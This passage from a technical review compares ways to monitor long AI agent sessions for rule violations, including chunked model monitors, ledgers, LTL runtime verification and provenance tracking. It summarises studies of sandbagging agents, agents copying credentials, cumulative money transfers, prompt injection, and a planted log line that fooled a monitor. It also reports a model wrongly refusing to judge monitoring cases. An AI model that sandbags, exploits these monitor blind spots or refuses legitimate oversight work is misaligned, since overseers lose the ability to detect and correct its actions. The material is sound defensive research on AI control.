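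The best evidence for chunking on real agent transcripts involves a violation that may be visible within a fairly short part of the transcript. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, released the MALT dataset because it had no reliable way to check its own monitors. The dataset contains transcripts that people reviewed for behavior that undermines tests, such as sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

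An experiment in August 2026 used 553 of these transcripts, 293 harmless and 260 examples of sandbagging, each at most 150,000 tokens long. GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript from 0 to 100, once after reading all of it and once in chunks of 20 messages. In the chunked version, the transcript's score was its highest chunk score. A score of 50 or more counted as an alarm.

The chunked monitor did worse than the unchunked one on only one transcript. Of the cases the unchunked monitor missed, the chunked one caught about 93 percent of those in which the agent had deliberately solved only part of a task, about 86 percent of those in which the agent had imitated a weaker model, and about 45 percent of those in which the agent had refused to do the work. Chunking made little difference for sabotage. Neither monitor caught any of the 53 transcripts in which the agent focused on irrelevant aspects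 of its task, or any of the 17 in which it gave up early.

Chunking produced these gains even though the model's context window holds a million tokens and the model finds planted facts anywhere in it in OpenAI's tests. The chunked monitor also raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless transcripts, so its true false-alarm rate on similar transcripts is probably below about 1 percent. However, the experiment used one small model and one chunk size, and in nearly all the sandbagging transcripts the agent was following instructions to behave badly. Taking the highest score is also a form of verdict-only chunking. It suits behavior that shows within 20 messages and would miss the 60 refunds.

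### Five steps of history

A monitor that approves each action as it happens can limit its reading to the last few steps. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) compared several such limits on runs in which a coding agent at some point does something unauthorized, such as copying credentials or installing a hidden service. Language models wrote the runs, based on 127 patterns of real incidents. The main measure is the share of detected cases in which the first alarm comes at the first unauthorized step or within the next three.

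| Steps GPT-4.1 mini could see | Alarms in time | Violations detected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current step only | 52% | 58% |
| Plus the 3 before | 56% | 60% |
| Plus the 5 before | 59% | 62% |
| Plus all earlier steps | 55% | 60% |

The researchers conclude that a long history dilutes the signal with irrelevant early steps. If so, this happens at surprisingly short lengths, since the runs had only 3 to 20 steps. The last two settings in the table give the model identical text for the first six steps of any run, so the whole difference between their results must come from later steps.

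The four-point difference is small, though, and could be partly chance, because each figure for timely alarms rests on fewer than 400 detected cases and has a sampling error of about 2.5 percentage points. The comparison also comes from a set of runs on which the monitor did poorly, raising false alarms on 36.4 percent of clean runs. On a separate set, where it saw five earlier steps, it detected 95.4 percent of violations and raised false alarms on 5.6 percent of clean runs. The comparison is a reason to test a short history, but weak evidence that five steps is the right number. A monitor limited to five steps also could not check rules B to E unless it kept a note.

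### Splitting the policy instead of the transcript

An operator can also give each reader one rule to check. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations, each with policies averaging about 16 to 33 rules, depending on the difficulty level. Models had to name every rule a conversation broke. The scores are averages across four levels of strictness, the strictest of which requires an exact match.

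| Model | Whole policy at once | One rule at a time |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 22.5 | 44.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | 23.6 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.2 | 55.5 |

The two smaller models, which OpenAI designed to apply policies written by their users, gained far more than GPT-5.5. Most of the gain for the larger of the two came on policies whose rules had exceptions or extra conditions, where its score rose from 12.1 to 64.7. GPT-5.5 also improved on those policies, from 56.8 to 69.9, but its score on simple lists of independent rules fell from 70.7 to 64.5.

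Part of the benefit comes from preparation, because a model checking one rule also received the parts of the policy relevant to that rule and no longer had to find the exceptions itself. The cases were also short, averaging 1,600 to 4,300 tokens, so the test didn't measure performance on long transcripts. For the 600,000-token session, splitting by both rule and chunk would take 60 calls (five rules for each of 12 chunks), and the readers would process three million tokens of transcript in total.

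### False alarms and overlapping chunks

False alarms add up over chunks as they do over repeated checks. If 12 independent readers each wrongly flag 2 percent of clean chunks, the monitor flags about 22 percent of clean sessions. To keep the session rate at 2 percent, each reader could wrongly flag only about 0.17 percent of clean chunks.

Checking every step separately produces many more false alarms. The 5.6 percent false alarm rate in *StepShield* corresponds to a false alarm on about one step in 220, if the steps are independent. At that rate, a clean session of 4,000 calls would produce about 18 false alarms. Real violations may also be rare. Felicia and colleagues calculate that 60 percent of their monitor's alarms are correct if 8.1 percent of runs contain a violation, but fewer than 2 percent are correct if one run in 1,000 does.

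Readers that return counts don't raise alarms themselves, but their errors add up. If each of the 12 readers counts one refund too many, the total for a session with 40 refunds will be 52.

Chunk boundaries can also separate related text, such as a command and its result. Overlapping the chunks helps, because if neighboring chunks share 5,000 tokens, any stretch of up to 5,000 tokens lies entirely within at least one of them. Covering the session with 50,000-token chunks then takes 14 readers instead of 12 and about 11 percent more reading. With this overlap, one reader can see all of a breach that spans a few neighboring calls, but not one that depends on an approval notice 2,000 calls back.

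Overlap can make readers count some calls twice. About 11 percent of the calls appear in two chunks, so a session with 48 refunds would on average seem to have 53. Likewise, if two readers include the same switch command, the combined result would reverse the logging setting twice, which cancels the change. The operator can prevent this by having each reader report only on the calls in its own part and use the overlap as background.

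### What a summary leaves out

Free-text summaries don't commit the operator to a particular table, but a reader may leave out a detail that matters only in a later chunk. For example, the reader of chunk 2 might write "created report.csv for the auditor" without mentioning that the file contains raw invoice rows, and the reader of chunk 9 would then see nothing wrong with sending it. A summary is safe for a given rule only if, as with state tables, any two chunks with the same summary could replace each other in every possible transcript without changing the verdict.

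In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested a related design on an agent that makes bank transfers. One model reads the whole transcript and extracts a neutral list of relevant facts, which they call a ledger. A second model sees only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5. They compared this design with an ordinary monitor that scores the full transcript. On transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an ordinary monitor gave harmful and harmless transcripts nearly the same average score. With the ledger, the averages differed by more than 1.5 points on most types of violation.

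In the cumulative type, the agent made three transfers of $3,100, with harmless messages between them, instead of a single prohibited transfer of $9,500. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused to judge these cases, apparently because it misclassified the task as a request to help with money laundering. Asking for a neutral list of facts avoided the refusals, but the neutral wording sometimes hid the pattern from the second model, which then gave scores that were too low.

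The comparison is somewhat biased toward the ledger, because the first model's instructions were specific to each type of violation and told it which facts to extract, while the ordinary monitor was told only to look for concerning behavior. Telling monitors what to look for helped greatly in *The Oversight Gap*, so some of the ledger's advantage may come from better instructions.

A ledger built for one policy may also be useless for another. If it records transfers but not who approved them, an auditor checking a policy about approvals has to go back to the transcript.

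## Leaving the bookkeeping to a program

A list of facts taken from a transcript doesn't have to go to another model. An ordinary program can process it, and a program can add, compare and store values without a transformer's difficulties. The work then divides in two. A labeler turns each step of the transcript into simple true-or-false facts, such as "this call is a refund", and the program uses those facts to update a count or a setting. For the refund cap in rule B and for rule D, a few lines are enough:

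```
refunds = 0; logging = on
for each call:
    if refund: add 1 to refunds
    if switch: reverse logging
    if refunds > 50: report a breach of rule B
    if write and logging is off: report a breach of rule D
```

The same loop works for 40 calls or 4 million. Rule E needs a list of five entries and a line of code that swaps two of them. The limits on circuits, precision and length generalization don't apply to this program, so its wrong verdicts come from wrong labels, an incomplete log or a badly written rule.

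### Verdicts on an unfinished session

Writing a new loop for every policy is laborious, and mistakes in it are hard to spot. Engineers who monitor safety-critical software often write their rules in LTL instead and let one general program check any formula. An LTL formula combines facts using "not", "and" and "or", plus operators about time. "Next $p$" means that $p$ holds at the next step, "eventually $p$" that it holds now or later, and "always $p$" that it holds from now on. "$p$ until $q$" means that $q$ holds at some point and $p$ holds at every step before it. Alamdari and colleagues give the example that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives:

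$$
\Box(\text{invoice} \to \Diamond\,\text{paid}),
$$

where $\Box$ stands for "always" and $\Diamond$ for "eventually".

Such a formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of steps, but a monitor has only the steps so far, so it gives one of three verdicts. The rule is violated if no continuation could make the formula true, satisfied if every continuation would, and undecided otherwise. Rule A is undecided until the first deletion and violated from then on. The invoice rule stays undecided for the whole run, because the company may still pay an open invoice and new invoices may always arrive. An auditor can call an unpaid invoice a breach only after the session has ended.

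### Rewriting the rule after each event

Alamdari and colleagues check formulas by progression. The monitor holds a formula that describes what the rest of the session must satisfy, and it rewrites this formula after every event. A plain fact becomes "true" or "false" according to its label. Two of the rewriting rules are

$$
\mathrm{prg}(\Box\varphi) = \mathrm{prg}(\varphi) \land \Box\varphi, \qquad
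\mathrm{prg}(\varphi\,W\,\psi) = \mathrm{prg}(\psi) \lor \big(\mathrm{prg}(\varphi) \land (\varphi\,W\,\psi)\big).
$$

Here $W$ is a weaker "until", which also allows $\varphi$ to hold forever if $\psi$ never does.

For rule C, suppose that approval is missing at the start and that the labeler marks three kinds of event: notices that grant approval, notices that revoke it, and external emails. Let $N$ stand for "no external email until the next grant", or $\neg\text{email}\;W\;\text{grant}$. Rule C is then $N \land \Box(\text{revoke} \to N)$, and a short session changes it as follows:

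| Event | Formula for the rest of the session | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | $N \land \Box(\text{revoke} \to N)$ | undecided |
| grant | $\Box(\text{revoke} \to N)$ | undecided |
| email | $\Box(\text{revoke} \to N)$ | undecided |
| revoke | $N \land \Box(\text{revoke} \to N)$ | undecided |
| query | $N \land \Box(\text{revoke} \to N)$ | undecided |
| email | false | violated |

The grant makes $N$ true, so $N$ drops out of the formula. The revocation brings $N$ back through the "always" part, and the last email makes $N$ false, which makes the whole formula false. If the program removes repeated parts, the formula takes only three forms, one for each state of rule C's automaton.

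An automaton would give the same verdicts, but a formula is easier to read and shows what the agent still has to do or avoid. The operator can also add a rule during a run without rebuilding anything. But progression sometimes gives its verdict late. For example, a rule that requires a confirmation at some point and also forbids all confirmations is violated from the start, yet progression leaves it undecided until a confirmation arrives. Such formulas seem to be rare in practice.

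### TRAC and its comparison with model judges

The algorithm that Alamdari and colleagues built on progression is called TRAC, for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. It repeats four operations at each step:

1. The labeler lists the facts that hold, using the history so far if necessary.
2. Progression rewrites the formula.
3. If the formula has changed, TRAC saves the step as evidence for its verdict.
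4. TRAC reports "violated" if the formula is now false, "satisfied" if it is true, and "undecided" otherwise.

TRAC is provably sound for transcripts of any length if the labeler never assigns a wrong fact or omits a relevant one. Once TRAC reports a violation, no continuation can satisfy the rule, and once it reports satisfaction, no continuation can break it. The proof gives no guarantee for a labeler that makes mistakes.

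They tested TRAC on logs of language-model agents in three simulated environments: a delivery service with 20 packages, a cooking game and a science task with a thermometer. The agents were told to follow rules, such as delivering package 3 before package 2, but sometimes broke them. Some language models acted as judges and looked for violations directly, using the rules alone, the rules with examples, or the rules with examples and a correct list of facts for every step. The same models also served as TRAC's labelers. They scored each method by F1, which is high only if the method finds most of the violations and most of its reports are right.

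Across 40 runs, TRAC had the highest scores. Small models used as labelers did better than much larger models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving judges the correct facts did not reliably improve their scores, so recognizing individual events was not their main difficulty. The models that Bertsch and colleagues tested likewise gained little from seeing the right category beside every item.

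The comparison somewhat favors TRAC. The reference answers came from running TRAC with hand-written labeling code, so if a formula misrepresented its English rule, the judges would lose points for reading the English correctly. The version in the experiment also restarted each rule after a violation. Applied to rule B, it would report the fifty-first refund and then nothing until the 102nd, and a judge that also flagged the fifty-second would be marked wrong. Newer judges may also do better, since the ones tested date from 2024 and 2025.

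The labelers were right about 98 to 99 percent of the facts in the science task. They were nearly as accurate in the cooking game, except for a 7-billion-parameter model that reached 87 percent. On deliveries, every model scored between 77 and 79 percent regardless of size. Using a larger labeler evidently doesn't fix these errors, which may come from how the log describes the facts.

### Gaps, rules and facts

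Alamdari and colleagues tested judges on timing alone by generating artificial logs in which each step was a sentence about an animal, a shape, a color and a number, so recognizing an event was trivial. The simple rule required event A and then, at some later step, event B. The complex rule was a tree of alternatives with 16 branches, each listing events that had to occur in order. Half the logs satisfied the rule.

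With the simple rule, smaller models began to fail when about 10 steps separated A and B, and their accuracy fell close to guessing as the gap grew toward 1,000. The strongest models handled the simple rule but declined in the same way on the complex one. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20 and as each step described more objects, though the strongest models again declined only on the complex rule. Wording the rules more precisely or adding the LTL formula did not reliably help. The researchers did not test TRAC here because, with correct labels, it would have made no mistakes.

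The researchers also used TRAC to prevent violations. At each step, it samples possible continuations and estimates the chance of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk is too high, it chooses among several outputs, adds the unmet part of the rule to the agent's prompt, or lets a more cautious model choose the action. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations with little loss of performance.

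### Sums and settings outside the formula

LTL over events can't express rule D or add up dollars. Code can solve both problems by keeping the number or setting and passing the formula only the result of a comparison. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a system called ContrAgent that works this way. Before each call, it updates its counters and works out facts such as "the number of refunds is at most 50", which the formula uses like any other facts.

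For rule D, the program tracks the logging setting, and the formula only has to require that logging is on at every write. For the other half of rule B, the program keeps a table of customers' totals and checks whether the proposed refund would take this customer past $10,000. The formula therefore doesn't need to list 10,001 possible amounts or an unlimited number of customers. The time ContrAgent needs per event depends on the formulas, not on how long the session has run.

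Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark that requires agents in seven kinds of business to follow written procedures. The table gives averages for agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
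| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

When the procedure was in the prompt, agents did worse as procedures grew, completing only 18 percent of the permitted tasks when there were ten or more conditions. With ContrAgent, they completed at least 77 percent regardless of the number of conditions. However, SOPBench supplies each procedure as a graph of conditions, which is much easier to turn into formulas than an ordinary policy document.

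### Following files and permissions

Rules about where information came from need a different kind of state. In the invoice case, the monitor has to know that report.csv contains rows from a confidential file. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built records each tool call with its actual arguments and effects, and never relies on the agent's own description of them. From these records it maintains a graph that shows which files the agent derived from others, where it copied them and to whom it granted access. If the agent writes a new file $z'$ after reading $z_1, \dots, z_k$, the new file inherits the ancestry $\mathcal{L}$ of all of them:

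$$
\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \mathcal{L}(z_1) \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{L}(z_k).
$$

This is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have copied nothing from some of those files. In the invoice case, even a file of totals has the raw rows among its ancestors, so the monitor also has to check how the agent derived it. Over thousands of calls, nearly every file could end up with a confidential ancestor, and ancestry alone would then do very little to distinguish one file from another.

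The researchers tested the monitor at 120 points where an agent was about to break a rule and 120 where its action was legitimate. It detected 95.0 percent of the local violations and 86.2 percent of the cumulative ones, with five false alarms. Removing parts of the monitor showed what each contributed:

| Version | Cumulative violations detected |
|---|---:|
| Full monitor | 86.2% |
| Without links between files | 60.0% |
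| Without comparison to the user's policy | 37.5% |
| Without any cumulative state | 20.0% |

Each check took a median of 24 milliseconds and used no language model. When the monitor could also block actions, the number of malicious runs that ended in an unauthorized effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The 80 cumulative cases were scripted variants of only 16 situations, so the detection rates are less certain than they would be with 80 independent cases.

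### Blocking a call and letting the agent recover

Procedural checks can also reveal problems in a run even when its result is correct. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a version of LTL with variables, which can express rules such as "the agent must later close every file it opens". The system takes its basic facts directly from tool names, arguments and results, so no model has to judge them. Each run's compliance score is one minus the weighted share of rules that the run broke.

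They tested seven models on 12 types of workflow that required up to 50 tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer 94 percent of the time but passed only 15 percent of the checks on the overall order of calls. An auditor who looked only at final answers would have missed most of these ordering violations.

The system can also check each call before it runs. In the milder setting, it blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it unchanged. Compliance rose for five of the seven models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and fell slightly for the other two. In the stricter setting, it ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Four models did worse in this setting than in the milder one or with no enforcement, because ending the run left them no chance to correct themselves. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping halfway through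 a real transaction can do damage. The system checks rules that require something to happen eventually only after the run has ended.

### What recorded logs leave out

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests temporal rules on logs published by other researchers. It uses MonPoly, an established monitor whose logic can refer to data values and clock times. Each of the paper's five general rules requires approval before a risky action, such as deleting something, moving money or sharing a file.

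The monitor flagged 71.8 percent of the attacks in STAC, where a series of ordinary-looking tool calls adds up to harm. In AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, it flagged 70.1 percent of successful attacks on GPT-4o and 29.3 percent of harmless runs. At these rates, if one run in 100 contained an attack, about 2 percent of the monitor's alarms would be correct.

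Three other monitors, one of them formally verified, flagged the same number of STAC attacks, so the checking was not at fault. But none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs recorded an approval, because the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. A rule that requires earlier approval therefore in effect bans risky tools. In banking tasks, which often involve legitimate transfers, the monitor flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also 79.2 percent of harmless runs. By contrast, in τ-bench, where users and agents converse, 52.5 percent of runs contained explicit permission before the agent changed anything. None of the three attack benchmarks in the study recorded clock times, so a rule such as "consent expires after 24 hours" could not be tested on them.

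Rules that used more of the history were more precise. One rule allowed transfers only to payees who had appeared earlier in the account data. It flagged 24.0 percent of harmless banking runs, compared with 44.0 percent for the general rule on transfers, though there were only 25 harmless runs. It also detected fewer attacks, 70.0 percent compared with 79.2 percent.

Kekatos and colleagues then found that an attacker could defeat this rule by planting one line that looked like an account entry, which made the monitor accept 94 percent of the runs it had flagged. A program that records everything it reads correctly can still be wrong if an attacker can write part of the log. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if its name was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the detection and false alarm rates did not change.

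### One wrong label in a thousand

Kekatos and colleagues labeled tools by searching their names for keywords. One keyword for approvals, "ack" (short for "acknowledge"), also matched "Slack", so some messaging tools were labeled as approvals. After the researchers fixed this and a similar error, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6 to 70.1 percent.

Even a much better labeler can make the result of a long session wrong. If it makes one independent mistake per 1,000 events, only about 2 percent of 4,000-event sessions have every label right, the same share as for written logs with that error rate. The effect on the result depends on how the program uses the labels. For rule D, the final setting is no better than a coin toss, even though the program carries out every update correctly. But a count is off by only a few, because 4,000 events produce four mistakes on average.

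| Rule | Effect of one wrong label in 1,000 over 4,000 events |
|---|---|
| A: no deletion | 98% of clean sessions appear to contain a deletion |
| B: at most 50 refunds | the count is usually about 4 too high |
| C: email only while "granted" | a mistaken status lasts until the next notice |
| D: no writes while logging is off | the final setting is right 50% of the time |
| E: pay only the verified account | the label is in the right place about 31% of the time |

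The figure for rule E assumes that each mistake omits or invents a random swap. The count in rule B is usually too high because very few events are refunds, which leaves many more chances to invent one than to miss one. An error of four is harmless in a session with 20 refunds, but in a session with 48 it would cause a false alarm about three times in four.

Rule A requires almost no memory but still does badly, because a single false deletion raises an alarm that nothing later cancels. The operator can have a person or another model check the flagged call, which is easy for a local violation. For rule D there may be no such call to check, because the first mistake reverses the setting, and the program then flags legitimate writes and accepts forbidden ones until another mistake reverses it again. To have the right final setting 99 percent of the time, the labeler could make only about one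 mistake in 400,000 events.

Treating errors as independent is a simplification, since a labeler that misreads one kind of command will probably misread it every time. Repeated errors are easier to find in testing, but they can affect every session.

The operator can avoid many of these errors by using exact matching instead of a model wherever it is enough. If a dedicated tool is the only way to switch logging on or off, a program can find every switch by searching for that tool's name. If a model has to interpret the commands, code can still narrow down the candidates first. With 12 candidates to label instead of 4,000 events, the same error rate gives a 98.8 percent chance that all the labels are right.

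A better log can remove the problem. Kekatos and colleagues propose 12 fields that every log entry should contain, including the system's state before and after the action. If each entry recorded whether logging was on, a monitor could identify a forbidden write from its entry alone, and rule D would become a local rule.

### Monitors that use tools or write code

In the approaches described so far, people write the program or the formulas, but a monitor could also be a language model that uses tools to do its own bookkeeping. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) studies what tools add, mainly for recurrent models with a memory of fixed size. It considers tasks in which the number of likely outputs grows without limit as problems get larger, such as adding increasingly long numbers. A model with fixed memory must eventually fail at these tasks, even if it writes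 out its reasoning or makes a single tool call, because it has too few internal states to produce all the outputs.

This result applies to a recurrent monitor that must list the total for every customer. It doesn't rule out one that only raises alarms, because a yes-or-no verdict isn't such a task.

The limit disappears if the model can keep using a tool that reads and writes an external memory. Malach and colleagues proved that for every computable task of this kind, some set of worked examples lets a simple learning procedure generalize to any length. The model moves a pointer one cell at a time, and its next action depends only on its current state and the symbol at the pointer. There are finitely many combinations of state and symbol, so once the examples cover nearly all the combinations that matter, longer problems introduce few new ones.

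In their experiments, the recurrent model Mamba learned addition from numbers of up to five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. Transformers trained on the same examples failed to extrapolate. One of them could attend only to a limited stretch of recent text, which gave it a fixed-size memory like Mamba's, but it still did poorly. A transformer with an external memory therefore won't necessarily use it correctly for 4,000 steps.

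Writing a program avoids those steps. The model writes a loop once, and the computer runs it on all 4,000 calls. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab keep the long input in a programming environment instead of placing all of it in the model's context. The model writes code to inspect the input and can call a language model on selected pieces. For rule B, the code could go through the calls, call a model on any that are unclear, and add up the answers.

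On inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens, this system consistently outperformed GPT-5 reading the text directly. Code alone was enough to handle inputs beyond the context window, but on dense tasks such as OOLONG, the system sometimes also needed to call a model. The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to work this way on a task that required counting and reproducing passages, and it generalized to inputs longer than those in training.

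A program written by a model can contain mistakes, such as treating "ack" as an approval. But the operator can read the program, test it on sessions with known answers and reuse it unchanged, which is not possible with a count that exists only in a model's internal vectors.

### Rules and effects outside the program's reach

Some rules are hard to state as formulas over simple facts. Alamdari and colleagues mention a requirement to greet customers warmly before anything else. A formula can check that the greeting came first, but the labeler has to decide whether it was warm. When a policy forbids "unnecessary" access to personal data, nearly all the difficulty is in labeling which accesses are unnecessary, and a temporal formula adds little.

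A formula can also be precise and wrong. The pattern "every email requires an earlier approval" looks like rule C but would still allow emails after someone has revoked the approval. Xiao and colleagues have a model draft the formulas and then translate each one back into English for a person to review, which could catch such errors. Exact checks also enforce rules that the people who wrote them may have considered minor. In another benchmark, 97 to 99 percent of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn.

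It is still unclear how far formal rules can replace judgment. On R-Judge, a set of 571 records labeled safe or unsafe, Kekatos and colleagues' general rules flagged only 23.6 percent of the unsafe records and 16.3 percent of the safe ones. The researchers concluded that most of the harm was in the meaning of the text. Xiao and colleagues' rules flagged 87.0 percent of the unsafe records, and 97.0 percent of their alarms were correct. But the team wrote these rules from the benchmark's own list of risks, and some could match patterns in the text, so they might do much worse elsewhere.

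Other rules concern more than one session. To check that one customer's data never affects another customer's answers, an auditor has to compare runs that differ only in that data. Elkoussy and Perez note that an LTL formula can't express this because it describes a single run.

Finally, a program can't account for events that the log omits. If a colleague switches logging off from another computer, the agent's transcript doesn't show it, and the program for rule D is wrong from then on. When Hossain and colleagues gave their monitor only partial records, it detected 63.8 percent of the cumulative violations instead of 86.2 percent.

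Hossain and colleagues' monitor returns a separate verdict, "unknown", when it detects that evidence is missing, so that a gap in the records isn't presented as proof that an action is safe. The operator still has to decide how to handle these cases. With partial records, blocking every "unknown" action cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7 percent. They suggest sending such cases to a person with a note of what is missing. In the logging setting, having the monitor query the system directly before each write would be simpler.
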